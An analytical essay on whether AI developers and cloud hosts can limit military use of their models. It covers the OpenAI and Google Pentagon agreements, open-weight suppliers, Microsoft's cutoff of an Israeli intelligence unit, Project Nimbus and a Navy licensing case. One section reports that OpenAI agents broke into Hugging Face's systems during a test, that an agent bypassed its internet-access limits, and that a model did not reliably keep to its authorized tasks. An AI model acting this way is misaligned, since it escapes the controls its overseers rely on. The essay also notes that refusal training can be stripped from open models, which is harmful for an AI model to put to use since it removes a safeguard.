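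On March 3, Altman told another staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on how to apply the technology but didn't want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* quotes him as saying that an employee might think "the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was bad", but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

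Altman did not give up the red lines by saying this, because a company can stay out of decisions about which country to strike and still object when a customer breaks its contract. But the two are hard to separate in practice. To decide whether an analyst is deliberately tracking Americans, someone at OpenAI would have to ask what the analyst is doing and why. Anthropic asked a similar question about an operation, and the Pentagon later cited that question as evidence that the company was a risk.

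Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March because she disagreed with the agreement, according to 72news.ru's *Бывший министр армии США стал советником в OpenAI* (2026). This is the clearest known case of a senior employee acting on an objection to the deal. A resignation doesn't stop a deployment and removes a critic from the company, though it can embarrass the leadership and make recruiting harder.

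OpenAI has since hired more people from the Pentagon. In November 2026, the former Army secretary Dan Driscoll became a senior adviser, partly to help the company's developers understand what national security institutions need. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, leads its national security strategic initiatives. According to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she is in charge of the limits, but the article doesn't describe any power to refuse a use. Former officials may spot a troubling request sooner than a researcher would, but they may also be more inclined to see it from the government's point of view.

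### The July principles

In July, OpenAI tried to make its decision-making more systematic. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that also apply to the company's existing Pentagon work. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the drafting and gave his independent judgment. OpenAI also held listening sessions and consulted employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. This consultation was much wider than the one for the February deal seems to have been.

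In its principles, OpenAI promises "a set process" for judging national security and law enforcement opportunities. Past decisions would guide later ones, as they do for courts, and OpenAI would share what it learned with employees as far as the law and security rules allowed. But the document doesn't name the people who decide, or specify whether the safety team has a vote, whether an employee can appeal, or whether anyone must review an existing use that changes.

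OpenAI also says it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment" with the partner. This goes further than the February post, which mentioned only termination for breach. The phrase still describes a pattern of conduct, so a single forbidden request might not qualify.

The weapons limit also became more flexible. OpenAI's red line in February barred the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In the July text, OpenAI opposes systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but says a human need not decide on every action. People could set the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance. Targeting gets heightened scrutiny but is not prohibited. OpenAI calls the two versions consistent. That is defensible if "direct" meant direct without human judgment, but many readers in February would have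 taken the red line to rule out more.

In August, OpenAI went further in disclaiming a supervisory role, stating in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". It offered public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and planned to pilot tools for examining records of AI-assisted decisions. Those bodies, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings.

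The offer could help, because an inspector general with clearances and legal authority can examine things no developer is allowed to see. It also leaves less for OpenAI to do. In February OpenAI told the public that it would verify compliance with the red lines itself, and by August it was stressing that others should do the checking. The August post doesn't strictly contradict the February one, since a company can check a customer's compliance with a contract without overseeing the government.

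### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI has paused its own work for safety reasons. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, an agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then announced a wider pause.

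Soon afterward, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

OpenAI could stop this work without asking a customer, because training runs and unreleased models are on systems it controls. The pauses are not a good test of its February terms, because they did not affect a model that the Pentagon was already using on a classified network.

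It is unclear whether they did. The September announcement covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for the company's most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it operate other software, as the Pentagon wants agents to do. On a broad reading, the pause could have included military users. But press reports mostly treated it as a pause in training, and the announcement doesn't mention classified copies. OpenAI's post on national security oversight, published the same day as the August announcement, doesn't mention a pause either, but it says the company keeps monitoring models and reviewing incidents after deployment.

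If OpenAI really controls which models it deploys and where, it could have told the Pentagon to switch off tool use in any affected model, and its cleared engineers could have confirmed the change. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra leaves a similar doubt, because a developer can supply a government customer with a version the public never gets.

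## Google's agreement and the other classified suppliers

Google signed its agreement for classified work in late April 2026, two months after OpenAI. Judging by the terms that have become public, Google gave the Pentagon more freedom than OpenAI did and kept less control over its own safeguards.

### The reported terms

The agreement is still secret. The Information, a technology news site, reported its terms from one person familiar with the matter, and most later coverage repeats that report. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post. A second source confirmed that the agreement permits "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Google Public Sector, the unit that sells to the US government, acknowledged the deal and called it an amendment to an existing contract. eWeek's *Google’s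 New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) identifies that contract as Google's $200 million contract, but The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* dates the earlier agreement to November.

The Pentagon may use Gemini, Google's family of models, for "any lawful government purpose". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". That sentence seems written to rule out the kind of approval role that Emil Michael accused Anthropic of wanting.

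Google had apparently hoped for stricter limits than it got. Host (2026), in *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings*, described the negotiations two weeks earlier, when Google had already accepted all lawful uses but proposed to restrict domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without "a human in the loop". The reported final text uses a vaguer phrase for weapons, "appropriate human oversight and control".

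In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to hand over Google's documents for the classified networks, and the government doesn't seem to have released them since. Without those documents, outsiders can't tell whether another clause defines or overrides these terms.

### Whether "should not" forbids anything

The agreement mentions both subjects that Anthropic fought over. It states that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons (including target selection) without appropriate human oversight.

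Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who also criticized OpenAI's contract, argues that this wording has no legal force. He reads it as a statement that such uses would be unwelcome, which the Pentagon could ignore without breaching the contract. Contracts usually create duties with words such as "shall" or "must", whereas "should" normally expresses a recommendation and "not intended for" only describes the product. The Pentagon also has express permission for any lawful purpose, and a recommendation is a weak basis for limiting that permission.

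Bullock has the better argument on the public wording. A lawyer for Google could answer that courts sometimes read "should" as a command when the rest of a contract shows that the parties meant one, and that two well-advised parties presumably meant this sentence to have some effect. But it can have an effect without binding the Pentagon. If Gemini picked out the wrong target, Google could cite the sentence in its defense, as a manufacturer cites a warning label.

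Even a binding version would leave the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, points out that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to act between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Because the phrase comes after both uses in the sentence, the Pentagon could also claim that it applies to surveillance, and that mass surveillance is acceptable with a supervisor watching. Google probably didn't mean this, but a careful drafter would have ruled it out.

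These terms would at most discourage the analyst's request to track demonstrators, which OpenAI's March additions probably forbid.

Bullock drew a similar contrast in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). He said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and Google's did not. He also said that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

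### Safeguards that the customer can have loosened

The clause on safety settings probably matters more than the weak prohibitions because it affects the one power a developer can exercise in advance. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety stack, while Google has agreed to change its safeguards at the government's request. Bullock reads the terms as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

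How far this duty extends is unclear. "Settings and filters" most naturally means the software around a model, which an operator can loosen without changing the model. Loosening refusals that come from training would mean supplying a new version of the model. If the duty covers only settings and filters, Google's safety team could still train Gemini to decline to list the demonstrators. But Google may be willing to go further. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, cited press reports in February that Google had already removed some "model-level restrictions" for the Pentagon's unclassified work (Turner 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

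The clause could also help Google learn about classified use. If the Pentagon asked Google to loosen a particular filter, Google's engineers would learn roughly what kind of work the filter was blocking. That might be the best information about classified use that the safety team ever gets, but Google would already be obliged to help when the team got it.

Google defends the deal partly by describing what it supplies. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a company spokesperson says Google supports work such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. Google provides access through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Gemini. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* contrasts this with building a custom military model. That is a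 real difference in what Google builds, but the contract lets the Pentagon connect the API to almost anything.

The Next Web also writes that Google cannot see the requests or answers on an air-gapped network. This is probably true of the people at Google who would most want to see them. However, Google is a cloud company as well as a developer, so it could run Gemini inside the network with its own cleared employees, which Anthropic never did. No public document shows who operates the machines or what those operators may pass on.

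### The principles that Google gave up

Google once had written rules that would have prohibited much of this work. When it bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the sale agreement barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

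In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract expire. It then published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. To apply them, it set up a formal review of new products and deals. One team made the first assessment, senior experts advised on harder questions, and a council of senior executives decided the most difficult cases. Executives therefore had the final say, but anyone who objected to a weapons project could cite a written rule.

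On February 4, 2025, Google removed both promises. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with the deletion. After that, an objector inside Google had to persuade the reviewers that a particular military project was unwise, because the principles no longer excluded it.

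Responsibility inside Google is also divided. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, develops Gemini and employs many of the people who study its dangers. Google Cloud, led by Thomas Kurian, sells computing services, and Google Public Sector deals with government customers. Hassabis and Kurian work under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The public accounts don't show who approved the April amendment or whether DeepMind's leadership had to agree.

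### A drone contest and a classified contract

Google's ethics review still seems able to stop a project. In early 2026, Google was competing in a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, with software turning a spoken word such as "left" into instructions for the drones. Google had advanced in the contest, but on February 11 it told the government that it was dropping out. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records reviewed by Bloomberg and reported by The Next Web.

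Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can decide that a doubtful project isn't worth its engineers' time. Still, the case suggests that reviewers kept some influence after the 2025 change. It was also an easy case to judge, because the product had one purpose, directing drones, and Google had not yet delivered anything. Google could leave the contest quietly and without breaking a contract.

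The April amendment would have been much harder to review. Gemini on a classified network has no single purpose, so a reviewer would have to judge every lawful use, including uses the Pentagon had not yet thought of. The accounts of the deal don't mention an ethics review. Reviewers who judge a project by its purpose can stop a drone controller, but they may approve a general-purpose model that an analyst could use for some of the same work.

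Refusing had also become riskier. The Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and Google, which was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, could see better than most companies what consequences a refusal might have.

More than 580 Google employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse the classified deal. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The signers argued that Google could not know how the military used its models on a secret network, and that the only safe course was to "reject any classified workloads". Google confirmed the deal the next day. The letter eventually gathered around a thousand signatures.

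This protest was far smaller than the one against Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that layoffs had since weakened employees' bargaining position and that Google had made organizing harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The Maven contract that Google gave up in 2018 was worth a few million dollars. By 2026, Google could say that its main competitors had accepted the same terms it had.

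Google did not announce the agreement to its staff. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues were unaware of it, and that the closest they got to an answer was a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not mention the deal. Formal channels for objecting to a contract are of little use to employees who don't know it exists.

The protests continued after the signing. DeepMind staff in Britain began trying to form a union, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In June a Google director resigned over the contracts and called the decision "unavoidable", according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026).

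### Turner's attempt to change the deal

Turner, a researcher with no formal authority, began his campaign in January by opposing Google's cloud sales to immigration agencies. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian, but none of them replied.

When the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum in February, Turner turned his attention to Google's own negotiations. He posted a warning in an internal DeepMind channel, and more than 125 colleagues marked their support. He approached those colleagues privately, and about 250 employees then signed a petition to Dean. In 2018, Dean and Hassabis had both pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner thought Dean could stop a deal by threatening to leave. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner doesn't know whether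 Dean ever threatened to leave, but he doubts it.

Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. He says experts on military and surveillance law praised it. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and more junior staff gave it a first review. The senior staff never answered Turner, and Google signed the agreement a few weeks later. He learned of the signing from a group chat and left on June 9. Dean left by early August, though nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon.

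This account comes from one participant, Turner, who could not see what executives said to each other. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have won unreported concessions or prevented something worse. But the proposal reached the people best placed to use it before the contract was final, when a developer has the most influence. They had no duty to answer it. If a safety researcher had held a formal right to a written response, someone at Google would at least have had to give reasons.

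### The eight suppliers of May 2026

Google's deal was one of several made within a few months. On the morning of May 1, the Pentagon announced seven suppliers for its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, applies the same phrase, "lawful operational use", to all eight.

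That phrase may hide large differences. In a letter to Pentagon head Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Congress had received no details beyond that phrase (Warren, 2026). She requested the full text of all eight agreements by July 20. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower language that it had refused to offer Anthropic. If it had, the government would find it harder to present Anthropic's limits as unacceptable in principle.

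It is also unclear whether the May agreements replaced earlier ones. Warren asked whether OpenAI's language had changed since February, and the same question applies to the agreement Google signed in April.

DefenseScoop reports that Michael told CNBC the Pentagon wanted proprietary model developers, open-source suppliers, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. Because these companies supply different things, they keep different powers to limit how the government uses the models.

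### xAI's terms

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, sells a proprietary model called Grok. By February 23, four days before Anthropic's deadline, xAI had reached an agreement for classified systems that allowed all lawful uses of Grok. The Pentagon therefore already had a replacement supplier when it made its final demand of Anthropic, even if Grok was not yet ready to take over Claude's work.

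No red lines comparable to OpenAI's appear in the public accounts of xAI's deal. If the contract has none, xAI's staff could object to the analyst's request only by showing that it was illegal. They would struggle to do that because the Pentagon's lawyers know more about the operation and the law that applies to it.

xAI does have people who might see how the military uses Grok. In 2025 it offered government customers forward-deployed engineers, cleared personnel and custom models for classified work, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. This was a sales offer, and the engineers' task was to make the product work.

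It is not publicly known whether xAI's safety staff had any say in the February agreement. The best evidence that they had a role is the July 2025 prototype contract, which includes risk forecasting and tabletop exercises. Safety staff could use that work to warn the Pentagon about Grok's failures, but under the published passages they could only advise.

### Open models on a secret network

Nvidia, with its Nemotron models, and Reflection are the open-source suppliers in the Pentagon's plan. DW describes Reflection as a startup making powerful open-source AI, but Warren pointed out that it had not publicly released any model when the Pentagon chose it, so it is uncertain what the company will deliver.

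The developer of an open model publishes the weights or hands them over with permission to modify them. Before doing so, it can test the model, train it to refuse certain requests, or decide not to release it. Once the Pentagon has the weights and the right to modify them, the developer no longer has any of the four powers.

Nvidia cannot review a use beforehand, because the Pentagon doesn't have to ask before giving the model a new task. Nvidia can also see no more of the secret network than Anthropic could. The main difference from Claude Gov is that Nvidia can't control how the model behaves after releasing it. Claude Gov kept Anthropic's refusal training until Anthropic supplied a new version, but Pentagon engineers can retrain an open model on examples of complying with requests it used to decline. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open models with a modest amount of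 such training. If Nvidia published a safer version, the Pentagon could keep using the old one.

The developer also cannot stop the service, because it isn't providing one. Ending support or withdrawing the model from the internet would not affect the copy inside the network. A license might allow the developer to sue over a forbidden use, but the developer would first have to find out about it, and suing would not immediately stop it.

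Open models attract the Pentagon because their suppliers can't threaten to leave in the middle of an operation. If the Pentagon can maintain the model itself, it doesn't need the supplier's agreement to keep using it. A developer that wanted to preserve its red lines would have to withhold the model from everyone, not only the Pentagon.

Open models have one advantage for outside scrutiny. A researcher without a clearance can download the public version and test how it responds to an invented file of phone locations, which nobody can do with Claude Gov. But if the Pentagon has modified its copy, the test shows only how the model behaved before the changes.

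### What the cloud host can see and stop

Oracle (2026) announced its own agreement "for lawful use". Like Microsoft and AWS, it can supply the computers on which other companies' models run. Such a host is closer to the analyst's use of a model than the developer is, and knows which accounts use the model, when, and how much computing they consume. Its records might show that an intelligence office had used a model heavily all night, but not that the office was using it to sort demonstrators.

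The Pentagon can hold the encryption keys to its stored files, but a model ordinarily has to process a request in readable form to answer it. Unless special hardware shields the data during that step, someone who controls the machine might be able to capture the text. The host's contract and the need-to-know rule are what stop its employees from reading the text for their own purposes.

A host could run a monitor like Claude Gov's and, if the Pentagon agreed, read its output, which Anthropic cannot do. The host would also need to know which uses the developer prohibited and have a reason to care whether they occurred.

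A host can do more than a developer to stop a use, at least physically. Its cleared operators could close an account, disable one model or shut down a whole service, even on an air-gapped network, because they work inside it. But closing an analyst's account might also stop the analyst's legitimate work, and disabling a model would affect every other office that relied on it. Operators would be unlikely to take such a step without instructions from senior management, who might not have the clearances to hear why it was necessary.

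The host would also need a contractual right to act. According to Nolan, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted terms similar to Google's, so they have apparently agreed to lawful uses in general. If either company cut off the analyst over a lawful request, the Pentagon could accuse it of breaking the contract.

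## Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense because of how the ministry was using them. Journalists had reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud. The ministry had bought Azure under Microsoft's standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

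### A review that found nothing

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. A later AP story, published by SecurityWeek as *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, reported that internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit.

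On May 15, after protests by its employees, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. Its own reviewers and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft added that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

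These limits do not explain what the review missed. The phone calls were apparently on Azure, which Microsoft runs, so the reviewers were looking at the right company's records but still found no violation.

### The Guardian's report on Unit 8200

The Guardian published its investigation on August 6, 2025, with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a late 2021 meeting at which Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate, customized area within Azure.

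Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people. Sources described a goal of "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

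Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli army said after publication that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings a few weeks later.

Some Microsoft employees probably knew more than headquarters did. A team of the company's engineers worked with Unit 8200, at times daily, and some of them had served in it. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but that they could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

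This is one anonymous account, but it is a reason for caution about relying on forward-deployed engineers, as OpenAI's agreement does. The engineers at Unit 8200 were as close to the customer as a supplier's staff can get. Either they did not recognize the breach, they did not report it, or nobody acted on their report.

### What Microsoft could prove without listening to the calls

On August 15, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with help from technical consultants. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave employees the interim result on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). He said Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content, to protect customers' privacy. The investigators instead used the company's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

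Microsoft found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Records like these show how much a customer stores, where, and which tools it pays for, but not what the files contain. On a bill, a large store of drone video might look much the same as one of recorded phone calls. Emails between Microsoft's staff and the unit could have shown what was stored, but Microsoft has not published any.

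Smith therefore did not claim to have proved that the ministry was conducting mass surveillance. Microsoft told the ministry what it would disable and gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use complied with the terms. This was sensible, because a supplier that refuses to read its customer's files could almost never act if it first had to prove what was in them.

Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Anthropic has a more basic problem than privacy commitments, since it says it has no access at all to the Pentagon systems that run its models.

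### Who decided, and what they cut off

It is not publicly known who made the final decision. Smith announced it, and a senior executive told Israeli officials, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. Lawyers directed both the internal and the outside inquiries. The public accounts do not mention any role for the staff who test Microsoft's AI models, or indicate whether Nadella or the board had to approve the decision.

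Microsoft disabled some subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It declined to confirm that the customer was Unit 8200, but press reports agree that it was. Microsoft continued the rest of its business with Israel's defense ministry, including software, professional services, other Azure services and AI translation, and it kept working on Israel's cybersecurity.

Hossam Nasr, one of the employees who lost their jobs after protesting, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said that most of the military's contract was intact. Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the same work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

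The ability to disable one subscription is still valuable because Microsoft could use it to penalize one unit's conduct and keep the customer. OpenAI mentioned termination as its only remedy when it announced its Pentagon agreement.

The decision came too late to affect the recordings because Unit 8200 had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes and cites sources who said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the army commented.

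An Israeli security official told the AP that the cutoff would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, though the official had an obvious reason to play down the effect. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost Microsoft's large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, and that changing providers would take time. On either account, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, which probably continued without it.

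### The findings and changes of 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was stepping down and praised his record on growth. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that he left after headquarters had investigated the subsidiary's work with the Ministry of Defense. The inquiry team, which included Covington lawyers, had visited the Israeli office and summoned him, according to Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe*.

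The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), summarizing the Globes report, says the main issue was whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several other managers also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by Microsoft employees, accused the company of trying to cover up its own actions, according to The National (2026). Microsoft has not publicly linked Haimovich's departure to the investigation.

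Microsoft ended the inquiry in June with a short public report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Nobody had examined the stored data, so the public still does not know exactly what it contained or how the army used it.

The summary lists five sets of changes. Microsoft is tightening its review of national security contracts before it signs them, and it will periodically check whether its policies still fit a project whose scope has changed. The periodic checks are more useful here, because Microsoft says it understood its work with Unit 8200 to be about cybersecurity, and a review done only before signing can't catch a customer who later uses the services for something else.

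Microsoft is also giving employees more guidance on its usage rules and has opened a channel, Trusted Technology Review, where they can anonymously report concerns about how customers use its technology. The team that runs the channel follows up on reports. By contrast, senior staff at Google never answered Alex Turner's proposal for overseeing military use. However, Microsoft does not promise that a report will lead to a decision or name anyone who must suspend a service if the concern proves correct.

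The remaining change concerns security clearances outside the United States. Microsoft says it will make sure employees in certain countries understand how to handle clearance requirements in their work for the company. The company does not explain what went wrong. Israeli employees with Israeli clearances may have known things they could not legally tell their American managers. They would have been in much the same position as the safety researcher who sees the analyst's location request.

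The ministry reportedly wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one is up for renewal at the end of 2026. It has already moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google, whose contract is very different.

### The Nimbus contract

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud and AI services for an initial seven years. The Guardian obtained leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and published an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call in October 2025.

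According to these documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their services, even if that use violates their terms of service or they later change their policies. If they did, they would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. EFF, a digital rights group, says the companies also reportedly can't deny service to particular agencies, including the military.

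Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to withdraw. According to a government memo, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. This reportedly helped them win the work over Microsoft.

Another clause reportedly requires the companies to warn Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data and bars them from disclosing the order. They would give the warning by sending Israel a payment based on the dialing code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States.

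Google would not say which demands it had accepted. A spokesperson said that the company had been very clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus, and that "nothing has changed". This is consistent with the documents, because the applicable policy could be one that Google adjusted for Israel, as The Intercept reported in 2024. Amazon said that it respects its customers' privacy and has no "visibility into their workloads". Both companies denied evading court orders. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law is baseless, but confirmed that "stringent contractual obligations" bind them.

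The reported Nimbus terms are worse for a supplier than an all-lawful-uses clause. Such a clause broadens what the customer may do, but the supplier could still suspend the service over an illegal use if the contract allows suspension for breach. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google and Amazon could not suspend Israel's service even over a clear violation of their own terms of service. A company that wants to keep the power to stop a military service therefore has to negotiate both which uses the contract forbids and whether the company may act on a violation before a court has ruled.

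### What would be missing on a US classified network

If a Pentagon intelligence office built a similar store of Americans' phone locations on a secret network and Microsoft hosted it, the company would still run the servers. Its cleared staff could presumably see the store growing and disable it.

Even Microsoft would find a smaller misuse much harder to detect. Thousands of terabytes of audio show up in a company's accounts, but an analyst who asks a model to sort one file of phone locations adds almost nothing to the bill. Records from a classified contract might themselves be classified, in which case Microsoft could show them only to lawyers and executives with clearances and a need to know.

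The clear ban in Azure's standard terms would probably be missing too. Microsoft has reportedly agreed to allow lawful uses in general on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it would have to show that the store was illegal or rely on a restriction it has not made public.

Microsoft also benefited from having a foreign government as its customer. It was risking money, since it had estimated in 2023 documents that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. But Israel's main response was to take its business elsewhere. The Pentagon can do that and can also exclude a supplier from other companies' military work, as it did to Anthropic.

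The journalists' reporting would be the hardest condition to replace. Microsoft's own review had cleared the ministry in May, and the company looked again only after the Guardian made what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations", which came from intelligence sources and leaked documents. Americans do leak secrets about surveillance, but they risk prison. Publishing a secret also does not declassify it, so a cleared Microsoft employee who knew such a story was true still could not confirm it to an uncleared executive.

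## Enforcing license terms against the United States

A developer that learns the Pentagon has broken a usage term can sue the United States. Its remedy would probably be limited to money, because courts rarely order the government to honor a contract, and the sum could be tiny. In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". The value of such a limit therefore depends partly on how courts treat a supplier whose license the government has broken.

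### The Navy's 429,000 copies

Bitmanagement, a small German company, makes software that displays 3D graphics. Between 2006 and 2012, the US Navy paid $36,480 for 119 licenses to Bitmanagement's program BS Contact Geo, which let staff view virtual models of naval bases. Each license originally covered one computer.

Bitmanagement normally required users to get a key from the company for each machine that ran its program. The Navy could not approve this on its secure intranet, so the company supplied keys that worked on any computer. It gave up a technical control to keep the customer, and then relied on the Navy to keep count of its own use.

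In 2011 Bitmanagement and the Navy agreed by email on a "floating" license. The Navy could install the company's program widely, and a tracking program called Flexera would limit how many people used it at once. The Navy began installing Bitmanagement's program across its network in July 2013 and eventually put it on more than 429,000 computers. But Flexera never tracked the part of the program that ran inside a web browser, so the limit failed. Bitmanagement sued in 2016 in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States.

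That court ruled for the Navy in 2019, finding that the company had permitted the copying through its emails and conduct. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit accepted this finding but overturned the result. Bitmanagement had permitted mass copying only on the condition that Flexera would count the users, so without the tracking the Navy had no permission. The government objected that Flexera couldn't track the software Bitmanagement had supplied. The judges replied that only the Navy could check whether the tracking worked, and that if tracking was impossible, the Navy could not lawfully have made the copies.

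Bitmanagement then asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The trial court awarded $154,400, or about 36 cents a copy, plus an amount for the delay. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025).

The trial court had estimated that if the two sides had negotiated in 2013, when the infringement began, they would have agreed on 597 more single-computer licenses at $200 each and 100 floating licenses at $350 each. It thought the Navy would have had the stronger position because Bitmanagement's revenue was falling by about half and the Navy was one of its most important customers.

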